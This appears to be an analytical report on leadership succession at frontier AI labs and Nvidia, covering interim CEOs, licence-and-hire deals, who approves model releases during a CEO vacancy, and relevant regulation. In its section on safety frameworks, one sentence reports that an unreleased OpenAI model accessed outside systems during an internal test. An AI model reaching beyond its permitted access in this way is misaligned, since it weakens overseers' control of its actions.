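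A chair who becomes interim CEO already knows the directors and does not have to win their trust. Guerdon Associates' *Are Interim CEOs a Better Solution Than Toughing It Out?*, a consultancy's advice to boards, considers this a low-risk arrangement, partly because the chair can judge internal candidates firsthand. But the board that supervises the CEO then has no independent leader. OpenAI's directors could not have used this arrangement in 2023, because they removed their chair, Brockman, on the same day they fired Altman.

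Later research suggests that the circumstances of the departure matter more than the appointment of an interim. *Reassessing the Impact of Interim CEOs*, in strategy+business, describes a study by Intintoli, Zhang and Davidson of 1,626 CEO changes between 1984 and 2007. Boards named an interim after 93 of 351 forced departures (26%) but only 37 of 1,275 voluntary ones (3%). Companies with interims did badly almost only when the departure was voluntary, and even then their share prices held up.

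One explanation is that a retirement usually gives the board time to prepare, so a board that still has no successor may be badly run in other ways. But the voluntary group also included deaths, illnesses and moves to other employers, which can surprise even a well-run board. The sample of 37 cases is also small.

Companies that need an interim CEO also tend to differ from other companies before the appointment. *The Selection of an Interim CEO* (Mooney, Semadeni and Kesner, 2017) examined 375 successions and found that boards appointed interims when they had forced out the CEO and had no successor ready. In PanAgora's data, companies that appointed interims had an average market value of $1.4 billion, compared with $4.5 billion for the others. Some of the poor performance that researchers associate with interim CEOs therefore probably began before the interims took over.

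Interim CEOs often do more than maintain the status quo. A study by He and Zhu of 413 interim CEOs at American companies between 1992 and 2014 found changes in financing, investment and inventory whether or not the interim later got the permanent job. About a third got it, and their companies' shares had performed about 10 percentage points better during the interim period than those of the rest. *Caretakers or Change Agents?* (Cheng and Morales-Solis, 2026) compared 5,144 successions and found that, after a board had dismissed a CEO for poor performance, interims changed strategy more than new permanent CEOs did. The layoffs Wong and Laforte made fit this pattern, although Mostaque formally resigned.

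An interim CEO who hopes to be promoted also has a reason to make the results look better than they are. PanAgora cites a 2015 study by Chen and three co-authors, which found that interim CEOs were more likely to manipulate reported earnings, though less so where the board supervised them well.

The appointment can affect the company long after the interim leaves. *Interim CEO Successions* compared permanent CEOs at large and medium-sized American companies between 2002 and 2016. Those who followed an interim did worse than those who took over directly, but the gap was smaller where boards found it harder to obtain and weigh information about candidates. Boards of frontier developers probably face this difficulty, since so few people have run one. Robert Langan of Esade found in *Are boards reluctant to remove poorly performing successors to interim CEOs?* (2026) that CEOs who followed an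 interim were much less likely to lose the job early for poor results, apparently because directors feared that another change would hurt the company.

A board can avoid appointing an interim CEO by keeping the departing one until a successor is ready. *Lame Duck CEOs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises a study of 1,739 CEO changes, in up to 31% of which the departing CEO stayed on in this way. During that time, the companies' shares beat the researchers' benchmark by 11% a year. This approach suits a planned handover, but a board that no longer believes what its CEO says can hardly leave them in charge.

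OpenAI's directors could not have used these averages to predict whether Murati or Shear would last the week. Intintoli and his co-authors excluded interims who served less than 45 days, and He and Zhu counted only the last interim when a company had several in a row.

### What helps an interim CEO stay in the post

The three appointments at OpenAI and Stability AI differed in several ways that could explain why only one lasted until the board found a permanent successor.

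| | Murati | Shear | Wong and Laforte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in post | About two days | About three days | About three months |
| Stated term | Until the board found a successor | None, but a 30-day plan | Until the board found a successor |
| Board | Negotiating with Altman | Split after Sutskever changed sides | Publicly behind them |
| Staff | Objected when the board replaced her | Threatened to leave | Some departures, no reported revolt |
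| Founder | Seeking to return | Seeking to return | Moved on |
| Main investor | Wanted the founder back | Wanted the founder back | Had wanted the founder out |

No board gave its interim CEO a fixed end date, so these cases cannot show whether setting one helps. It should help, because staff and suppliers would know how long the uncertainty could last. But it may also weaken the interim CEO, since anyone who dislikes a decision would know how long to wait for a successor.

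Murati's experience shows that the staff's trust in an interim CEO is of little use to a board if the CEO does not share the board's aims. Shear, by contrast, still had enough support among the directors to stay in office, but he could not run a company whose employees were preparing to leave. The directors had also weakened both of them by talking to Altman about his return, which gave employees a good reason to wait before accepting anyone else.

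The founder's behaviour probably mattered most. At OpenAI, Altman and Brockman were reportedly calling employees to condemn the dismissal, and Microsoft was ready to employ everyone who followed them. At Stability AI, Mostaque had endorsed the interim leaders and his investors were glad to see him go, so unhappy employees had no leader to unite behind. Even a board that has agreed on the interim CEO's term and settled its own differences beforehand cannot stop a popular founder from calling the staff. After a contested dismissal, it therefore needs an interim CEO who will defend the decision to employees on the first day.

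## What happens when a founder moves up or is hired away?

When Demis Hassabis gave up the top job at Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026, Sundar Pichai named his successor in the message announcing the change, so the lab did not need an interim CEO. Hassabis also stayed at Alphabet, whereas founders who leave for another company often take the best researchers with them.

### A promotion that looked like a demotion

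Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. He and Pichai told staff about the change at the end of the working day in London. A spokesperson said Hassabis would have few direct reports, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over its daily work as a senior vice president. He is responsible for the Gemini models, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve software developers. According to a later Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, he also has the final say on the lab's major decisions.

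In his published memo, Hassabis wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, was close. He wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture" and planned to do more at Isomorphic, because he thinks AI's most important use is improving human health. Pichai added in his own published message that the two had long been discussing such a role.

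Journalists' sources agree that Hassabis had already withdrawn from much of the daily management, but they explain it differently. The people who told Albergotti that nobody had forced Hassabis out said he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind engineer said Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from him. Both could be true, since a founder who is tired of running products may not resist when someone else takes them over.

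The transfer of power had begun by June 2025, when Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu a second post as Google's chief AI architect. Semafor's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* reported that he would answer directly to Pichai in that role while remaining Hassabis's technology chief. He then moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Several of Reuters' sources said he became the central figure in directing Gemini while other DeepMind leaders lost influence, and one said Google's co-founder Sergey Brin backed him.

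The Information argued that the August announcement didn't mean much, because Kavukcuoglu already ran the lab. That is largely right about the daily work, but many employees cared about what the change meant for the lab's standing. Most learned of it only when it became public. Nolan reports that some in London wondered whether Hassabis had been promoted or demoted, and whether he would eventually leave altogether.

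### The late model and the people who left

Google was struggling with its flagship model at the time. It had unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro in May and promised to release it in June, but missed that date and another in mid-July. Reuters reported that internal tests showed Gemini still lagged behind competitors in areas such as coding.

One engineer told Nolan that the trouble began in the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chat. Reuters' sources also blamed a shortage of computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders. A single leader might settle such disagreements faster. But Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year before his promotion, so the delays happened under him as well as Hassabis.

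Researchers had been leaving for months. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, announced he was joining Anthropic. The reasons employees gave Nolan included exhaustion, frustration at being behind and the hope of getting rich at a company about to list its shares. Google offered some staff large bonuses to stay.

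News of Jeff Dean's departure broke minutes after the news about Hassabis. Dean had spent 27 years at Google, where he helped build the early search infrastructure and co-founded Google Brain, the research unit that merged with DeepMind in 2023. He left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate scientific research, starting with experiments in machine learning. Nolan reports that Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company would let the team make choices that were not purely in its financial interest.

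Pichai's memo mentioned only Dean and Ghemawat. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the memo left out Vinyals, who led Gemini's technical work with Dean. Shazeer had already left, so Gemini had lost all three of its technical co-leads in about two months.

Google told Axios that the departures had nothing to do with Hassabis's move. The timing partly supports this, because his withdrawal took at least a year, whereas Discovery Loop's founders had come up with their idea only weeks earlier. Either way, Alphabet had prepared a replacement for the head of the lab but had to rebuild the leadership below him.

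Google kept a connection to the people it lost. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* reports that Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop and will supply its cloud computing, and that the two companies plan to work together on systems for machine learning. Dean's departure may also have hurt Google less than his fame suggests. The Information heard that he had become less central to Gemini, and Albergotti notes that he had few direct reports.

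### Who welcomed the change

Google Cloud's leaders hoped for a more commercial Gemini, and they were also pleased because they expected Kavukcuoglu to ease the arguments over who gets Google's AI chips. Google is short of the chips, which it designs itself, and Cloud wants them for customers while DeepMind wants them for research and training. Kavukcuoglu had been Cloud's main contact at the lab even before he moved to California.

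Some DeepMind staff also thought the lab needed a more involved leader. A former employee described Hassabis to Nolan as "known but not seen", and an engineer said Brin was far more hands-on. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View.

People outside the company were gloomier. Peter J. Liu, a researcher who used to work at Google, predicted that more talented people would leave. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, wrote that Google had to catch up on coding, but that Hassabis considered other research more important in the long run, such as world models, which simulate how an environment behaves.

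In August, the pessimists had good evidence. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Google's best released model behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepMind had no chance of returning to the frontier.

### Gemini 4 and the recovery

Google abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro in September. On September 30 it announced a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, initially for selected cybersecurity partners. Argon beat OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus on several tests but trailed on others, including two of the four coding tests Google published, according to The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reported that developers and businesses could use it from mid-October.

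On 28 October, Google announced another version, Carbon, which is designed for long engineering tasks and finding security flaws. It again started with selected security experts (Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon and Genie 4 AI models*). In November it released Neon, a mid-priced model that set daily records for use in Google's coding tool and the Gemini app. By the end of the month, Google had four new versions and was challenging Anthropic at the top of the industry's rankings. Gemini researchers who had kept the SemiAnalysis report on their desks as motivation demanded a retraction, according to Acento's *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo*, a Spanish translation of a Financial Times interview with Kavukcuoglu.

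The recovery shows that the lab could keep working, and even speed up, after its founder stepped back, but it is weaker evidence that the change of leader caused the improvement. Hassabis's farewell memo already mentioned progress on Gemini 4. Kavukcuoglu said the lab had identified the necessary investments six or seven months before the interview, which would be April or May, when Hassabis was still CEO. He attributed the faster pace to AI systems that help improve their successors.

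Four months is also too short to judge what Google lost. The June and August departures would hurt most in research that takes years to produce results, and that damage would not show up in a model already in training. Kavukcuoglu acknowledged that Hassabis no longer concentrates on large language models, though he said the two still work closely together.

### What a parent company makes easier

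Alphabet was better placed than a board that suddenly loses its founding CEO. The successor it chose had spent 13 years in the lab, started its deep learning team and led well-known research projects. He had also reported to Pichai for a year, so Pichai could judge his work before giving him the whole lab. OpenAI's directors had no comparable evidence about Emmett Shear when they hired him over a weekend.

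Google DeepMind's second advantage was money. Alphabet reported $120 billion in quarterly revenue in July and expected to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mainly on AI infrastructure, according to Business Standard. Google DeepMind could therefore cancel a flagship model and wait for the next one without persuading outside investors to keep funding the company. An independent developer that lost its founder and its main product in the same summer might have run into trouble with lenders.

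The third was Pichai's authority to make the appointment alone. Employees therefore had nobody else to lobby, which helps explain why unhappy researchers left one by one instead of organising a revolt like the one at OpenAI.

### What the lab lost in independence

The same authority let Google absorb more of the lab. At a staff meeting on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that daily work would stay the same but that several nontechnical teams would move into Google's corporate structure. Researchers who had reported to some of the departing leaders had been unusually free to work on projects unrelated to Gemini. Google did not immediately tell them what would happen to those projects.

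The missing CEO title worried people for a similar reason. An engineer told Nolan that many colleagues were upset at losing both Hassabis and some of the separation from Alphabet, but called the change a "small step" in a longer trend. Constantin (2026) recalls in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that Hassabis demanded and won more control after Google's image generator failed embarrassingly in 2024. Hassabis had a Nobel Prize and his own public reputation, so Pichai could not easily have ignored him. Kavukcuoglu's authority depends much more on the support of Pichai and Brin.

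Insiders quoted by Reuters said Hassabis had sometimes used his influence against projects that could have earned Alphabet money, though his allies denied that he neglected the business. A successor whom the commercial divisions welcomed may be less willing to resist them. Google disputes that power has shifted to California. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the lab would keep its research autonomy and separate leadership, much of which would stay in London.

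Staff were already testing how much influence they had. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter opposing an April 2026 agreement that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. In May a group in London began the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service, and some employees feared that managers in America would be harder to negotiate with. Hassabis was still DeepMind's CEO when Google signed the agreement, so his presence had not been enough to protect what these employees valued.

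### How a licence-and-hire deal works

When Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, it also hired most of the staff of his start-up, Inflection AI, and paid to use its technology. This was a licence-and-hire deal, in which a larger company hires a start-up's founder and key staff without buying the whole business. Such deals usually have four parts.

1. The larger company offers jobs to the founder and the researchers it wants most. The start-up agrees not to sue over the hiring.
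2. It pays for a licence to the start-up's models or software. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up still owns the technology and can keep using it or license it to others.
3. The start-up passes most of the fee to its investors, as a dividend or by buying back their shares.
4. The start-up keeps its name, its products and the remaining employees, and its board appoints a new CEO.

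Suppose investors have put $400 million into a start-up and a larger company pays $650 million for a licence. The board could keep $50 million to run the remaining business and spend $600 million buying back the investors' shares. The investors would get 1.5 times their money, much as they might from a modest sale. Employees the larger company did not hire would still hold shares, but in a company that had lost the people who made it valuable.

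The board can refuse to sell the licence, but it cannot make the founder stay. California, where many AI start-ups have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A board that refuses may therefore lose the founder anyway and have no licence fee to pass on to investors. This gives directors a strong reason to accept, even if the company would have been worth more in ten years if the founder had stayed.

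Buyers like these deals because they are quick and may avoid the merger reviews that a full purchase would face. In September 2024, however, Britain's competition regulator decided that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, though it then cleared the deal.

### Five companies after their founders left

The table compares three deals from 2024 with two from 2025. The deal with Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, differs from the others because Meta bought 49% of the company's shares instead of paying mainly for a licence. The sums are as reported at the time and cover more than the founder's services.

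| Company | Buyer | Reported sum | Founder who left | Successor | What became of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Mustafa Suleyman | Sean White | Turned from its consumer chatbot to selling AI to businesses |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | About $330 million | David Luan | Zach Brock | Gave up raising money for large general models and kept to software agents |
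| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer | Dominic Perella as interim, then Karandeep Anand from June 2025 | Moved away from training its own large models; agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over harm to young users |
| Scale AI | Meta, June 2025 | $14.3 billion | Alexandr Wang | Jason Droege, at first as interim | Cut 14% of its staff in July 2025 |
| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Varun Mohan | Jeff Wang, as interim | The start-up Cognition agreed to buy the rest of it three days later |

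None of the three companies from 2024 remained a serious competitor in training frontier models. They had lost many of the people who could do it, and their investors had already taken their money out. Character.AI had the most to build on because millions of people used its chatbots, which could run on models others had trained. Its new leaders also inherited the legal consequences of a product Shazeer had created.

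Scale AI's difficulty came partly from the buyer being Meta. Several of Scale's largest customers competed with Meta and did not want to show their training plans to a company that Meta half owned. Google and OpenAI reduced or ended their work with Scale soon after the deal. Even an excellent successor to Wang could not have removed that conflict of interest.

Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, shows how much an interim CEO can sometimes achieve. After OpenAI's planned $3 billion purchase of the company fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and leading researchers on a Friday. Jeff Wang, the head of business, became interim CEO. The company still had a product, paying customers and a sales team, and over the weekend he agreed to sell it to Cognition. Cognition promised that every remaining employee would share in the proceeds, which Google's deal had not guaranteed.

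The buyers took on key-person risk too. Shazeer moved to OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after Google had paid billions to bring him and his team back. Google kept its licence and whatever he had contributed to Gemini. A buyer can delay part of a founder's pay to encourage them to stay, but a competitor with enough money can compensate them for the pay they lose by leaving.

### Safe Superintelligence's second founder

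Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, lost its CEO to Meta without a licence-and-hire deal. Meta had reportedly tried to buy the company, which investors valued at $32 billion in April 2025. After Sutskever refused, Meta recruited the CEO, Daniel Gross, who left at the end of June 2025. A few days later, Sutskever announced that he was now CEO and that Daniel Levy, the third co-founder, had become president.

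Sutskever could easily take over as CEO because the company depended on him more than on Gross. Investors had backed his research, and the researchers had joined to work with him. The company also had no product or customers that a change of CEO might put at risk. Unlike the investors in Inflection or Character.AI, its investors received no payout, but they kept their shares in a business that still had its leading scientist.

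The change made Safe Superintelligence more dependent on Sutskever, who took on management as well as scientific direction. Hassabis had held both roles at a much larger lab and eventually gave up management. If Sutskever also gave up management, or accepted an offer elsewhere, Levy would be the only founder left to replace him.

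## Who decides on safety while the top post changes hands?

If a CEO leaves a week before the company is due to release a powerful model, somebody else has to decide whether the model is safe enough. Who decides depends on the company's safety framework, its published rules for testing dangerous capabilities and deciding whether to train a model further or release it. Each framework sets danger thresholds. One of Anthropic's, for example, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

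### Who holds which power

The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google's published account of its review bodies (2026).

| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Staff: the experts who draft a risk report | Committee: Safety Advisory Group | Committee: Responsibility and Safety Council |
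| Decides | CEO and another officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, together | CEO, or someone the CEO designates | Committee: Launch Review forum |
| Can block | Either of those two officers; in some cases also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board committee: Safety and Security Committee | Committee: Launch Review forum |
| Oversees or is told | Board and trust | Board committee and full board | Committee: AGI Futures Council |

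At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether plans to train or release models can go ahead, then promptly inform the board and the trust. The board and the trust must also both approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger already posed by other companies' models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* treats this as a special case, but it may come up often, because developers are most tempted to use the argument when competitors have similar models.

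OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards that OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. An interim CEO might therefore have to decide whether training should continue.

Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Its Launch Review forum approves models, and the AGI Futures Council brings together Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. In March 2026, the lab's web page *Responsibility & Safety* listed Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility, as co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council, which checks projects against the company's AI principles. Co-founder Shane Legg led a separate council on AGI safety.

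### If the CEO leaves a week before the release

Anthropic's policy gives the power to approve risk reports to whoever is CEO, not to Dario Amodei by name. An interim CEO could therefore approve them if the board had given that person the usual powers of the post. But the policy has no rule for a vacancy and names no deputy. Until the board appointed someone, a report would lack one of its two approvals, because the Responsible Scaling Officer could not give both.

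The timing of the release also matters. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with each new model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it promises a separate risk analysis, but its policy explicitly requires the CEO's approval only for the full reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer also has a standing duty to approve release decisions. In the week after a CEO left, this officer might matter more than the interim CEO, who could be reading the evidence for the first time.

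That officer may be a founder too. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, lists the "CSO", the CEO, the board and the trust as having a veto. This suggests that Jared Kaplan, the co-founder and chief science officer, held the post in February 2026. If he still does, Amodei's departure would leave an experienced colleague in charge of the process. But a dispute that drove out several founders could remove both signatories at once.

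OpenAI has a simpler chain of command. The interim CEO would inherit the decision on whether to release a model and could make it or delegate it. The Safety Advisory Group could not release the model on its own. If these rules had applied to a release due in the week of Altman's dismissal in 2023, the decision would have passed from Murati to Emmett Shear within days. Murati knew the models and the people who tested them, while Shear would have depended almost entirely on the advisory group, whose members had probably signed the letter threatening to resign.

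At Google DeepMind, a committee approves model releases, so approval does not depend on any one executive staying. The change of leader in August 2026 tested this only mildly, because Kavukcuoglu took over immediately. That autumn, the lab first released Gemini 4 Argon only to selected partners, a cautious start that suggests the review process kept working. However, Kavukcuoglu has the final say on the lab's major decisions, so a committee of people who report to him might find it hard to refuse him.

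An interim CEO who is unsure about a launch can delay it if the company can afford to. Sharma advises boards to have the chief financial officer work out the cost of a 90-day delay before approving any launch. At Anthropic, payments under the SpaceXAI contract alone would be about $9 billion over those 90 days at full capacity, while a delay would postpone some of the income meant to cover them. An interim CEO who already had the estimate could decide on safety grounds, without guessing whether a delay would cause a financial crisis.

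### Can a new CEO rewrite the framework?

A new CEO of Anthropic could not change the Responsible Scaling Policy alone. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish the new version, with a record of the changes, on or before the day it takes effect.

The requirement for two people to propose a change is weaker than it looks because the policy doesn't specify who appoints the Responsible Scaling Officer or who protects them from dismissal. A new CEO could presumably replace an officer who refused to cooperate. The board's approval is the stronger safeguard. The trust must be consulted on changes and can't veto them, but it elects most of the directors who vote on them.

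A company's safety commitments can change even when its CEO stays. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026, all under Amodei. In February it dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, Semafor reported. One executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". thezvi concluded that the policy rests on trust in the company because Anthropic can change it at any time.

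Some revisions loosened the rules, but in April Anthropic (2026) gave the trust the right to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Trustees worried about a new CEO's judgment could use this power to get a second opinion. The review might not delay a release, because reviewers have 30 days to comment and the policy does not yet require them to finish before the board and trust look at the report.

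OpenAI appears to change its framework the same way it makes decisions about safeguards, with the advisory group making a recommendation and the CEO deciding. If so, a new CEO would have more freedom to change the framework than one at Anthropic would, though the board's committee could still object. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal test. A CEO who arrived during such a rewrite could shape the rules and decide when to resume the paused work.

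Google DeepMind has published four versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* since May 2024. The latest, from April 2026, adds a section on governance. In an independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomed other changes but called that section "thin" and found that the framework still relied on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. Kavukcuoglu would probably need Pichai's support for a major change, but he would not need the approval of an independent trust.

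### The board committees that oversee safety

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation and can veto safety decisions, according to Fortune (2026). In September 2024, Zico Kolter chaired the committee, and its other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. Together with the full board, it can delay a release until its concerns are resolved.

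Altman used to sit on the committee but had left it by then, so his departure from the company would not disrupt its membership. The committee could stop an interim CEO from rushing out a model, but it depends on executives for information. OpenAI's directors complained in 2023 that Altman had misled them about safety reviews. An interim CEO who didn't know that somebody had skipped a test could mislead the committee by accident.

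A scholar quoted by Fortune argues that the 2023 board's attempt to protect safety made OpenAI less safe, because Altman stayed while safety-minded directors and researchers left. His claim that all the directors who cared about safety are gone goes too far, since D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat and was on the safety committee a year later. Still, committee members who remember how that dismissal ended may prefer delaying a model to confronting the CEO who wants to release it.

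Anthropic's safety and risk committee had two members in October 2026, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Sharma notes that the company's prospectus describes the committee as helping to oversee model safety and security. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the whole board has the power to approve risk reports and policy changes, so the committee's influence would depend mostly on whether other directors followed its advice. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names Reed Hastings as the lead independent director. He would be a natural person to coordinate the board if Amodei left, and he has been through a handover at Netflix.

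Ordinary investors could do little if Anthropic skipped a required approval from the trust. Sharma explains that outside shareholders can enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. Ordinary investors may have other legal remedies, but these are unlikely to work in time to affect a release a week away.

### What California and the European Union require

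California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) places most of its duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, and how internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework's procedures. The developer can choose who signs off on decisions made under the framework.

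California's law requires developers to review their frameworks every year and to publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. Anthropic has made a stricter promise, to publish changes by the day they take effect. Under the law alone, a new CEO could loosen the framework, release a model and explain the change almost a month later. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, which is a small sum for companies of this size.

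SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to offer them an anonymous internal channel. Directors and officers see the reports at least quarterly, but an officer accused of wrongdoing does not receive the report about them. This gives the board information that does not pass through the CEO, which could be valuable when the CEO is new.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The code goes further than SB 53 on internal responsibility. Signatories have to assign the tasks of overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring how well the company manages it, and auditing the whole system. Oversight falls to a board committee or an independent body, and the executive in charge of monitoring should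 not also be responsible for research or product development.

Signatories must send the EU's AI Office their full framework, and any update, within five business days of confirming it. The public may see only a summary. Signatories must reassess the framework at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works or that they are no longer following it.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU code addresses a change of CEO. A developer does not have to notify regulators that the person who approves its models has left, name a replacement for safety decisions or postpone a release. The company's duties continue under whoever is in charge. If an interim CEO released a model without the steps promised in the framework, the company could be in breach. A new CEO who changed those steps would have to disclose the change.

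Even this protection may not cover every power in the table, because two of the companies keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices align with the Californian law and the EU code. It has sections on who is responsible for managing risk and how OpenAI approves updates. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic (2026) has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A regulator might be able to enforce an approval rule in the legal document but not one found only in the voluntary policy.

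### When the safety leaders leave too

A new CEO depends on people who know which tests a model has passed, which results were ambiguous and what the company promised to fix. OpenAI has had trouble keeping these people. In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), citing Wired, reports that he joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over that role in 2024, when Lilian Weng left to co-found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

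Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems. She reports to Mia Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, whose new job covers both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and had far less time between releases, which made it harder to coordinate safety work.

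Chen defends the merger by arguing that safety staff will now influence a model earlier, when researchers can still change it easily. The danger is that one executive must both advance the research and judge whether it has gone too far. The EU code is meant to prevent that conflict, so OpenAI seems to need an executive other than Glaese to monitor risk.

Heidecke may not have been OpenAI's only loss that month. The day before Wired's story, Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that a top safety and policy executive would leave on 24 July. This could have been Heidecke or a colleague. Several former OpenAI employees had already moved to Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, described Heidecke's exit as part of a long series of departures and disbanded safety teams.

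Leadership of the OpenAI team that tests for the most severe dangers also changed repeatedly. Aleksander Mądry was head of preparedness when OpenAI announced the team in October 2023. He resigned on the day of Altman's dismissal the following month but later returned. In mid-2024, OpenAI moved him to other work, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Weng took over his responsibilities. Weng then left the company, and Quiñonero Candela moved to recruiting in 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that by December of that year the team had no permanent head and OpenAI was offering a salary of $550,000 plus shares to fill the post.

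OpenAI found a head of preparedness in early 2026, and that person was still there when Heidecke announced his exit, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. If Altman had also left that July, an interim CEO would have taken advice from an interim head of safety systems, a vice president new to her wider role, and a head of preparedness with only months in the job. Jain and Glaese did know the company well, though.

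Anthropic spreads some of this knowledge more widely by promising to share each full risk report with at least 200 employees. Before July 2026, it had promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular security clearance, but it narrowed that promise to protect sensitive information as the company grew.

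## What would a succession plan contain, and do the labs have one?

In a succession plan, a board decides in advance who will take over from the chief executive, and with what powers, in an emergency or a planned handover. Nvidia had no such plan when Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. Nvidia supplies chips and is not a frontier developer, but its eleven days without Huang are the most recent example of what happens when an AI company's board has not prepared.

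### Eleven days at Nvidia

Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and ran it for 33 years. CNN reports that he told Bloomberg in 2023 that the company "was built so that I know how ...". The danger was publicly known by January 2026, ten months before he left, when Bloomberg Law published *Nvidia Lacks Clear Successor for Superstar CEO Who Built Company*.

In its May proxy statement, which tells shareholders what they will vote on, Nvidia (2026) made the full board responsible for "management development". The duties it listed for the board's three committees did not include planning for the next CEO. The board had a lead independent director but no chair.

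On Sunday 8 November, Huang admitted an affair. US officials suspected that Alice Huang, a woman close to him but not related, was working with Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies this. The board opened an investigation and expressed confidence in him. On Wednesday the New York Times reported a second relationship, with an executive who reported to him, and the directors met that night to consider removing him. By Thursday he had resigned as president, CEO and director.

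Nvidia made Colette Kress, its chief financial officer since 2013, interim CEO and asked her to keep her finance job. Harvey Jones, a director who once ran the chip-design software company Synopsys, became Nvidia's first chair. Kress was a sensible emergency choice because quarterly results were due five days later and investors knew her better than any other executive except Huang. Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) adds that she called a company meeting for the day after the results.

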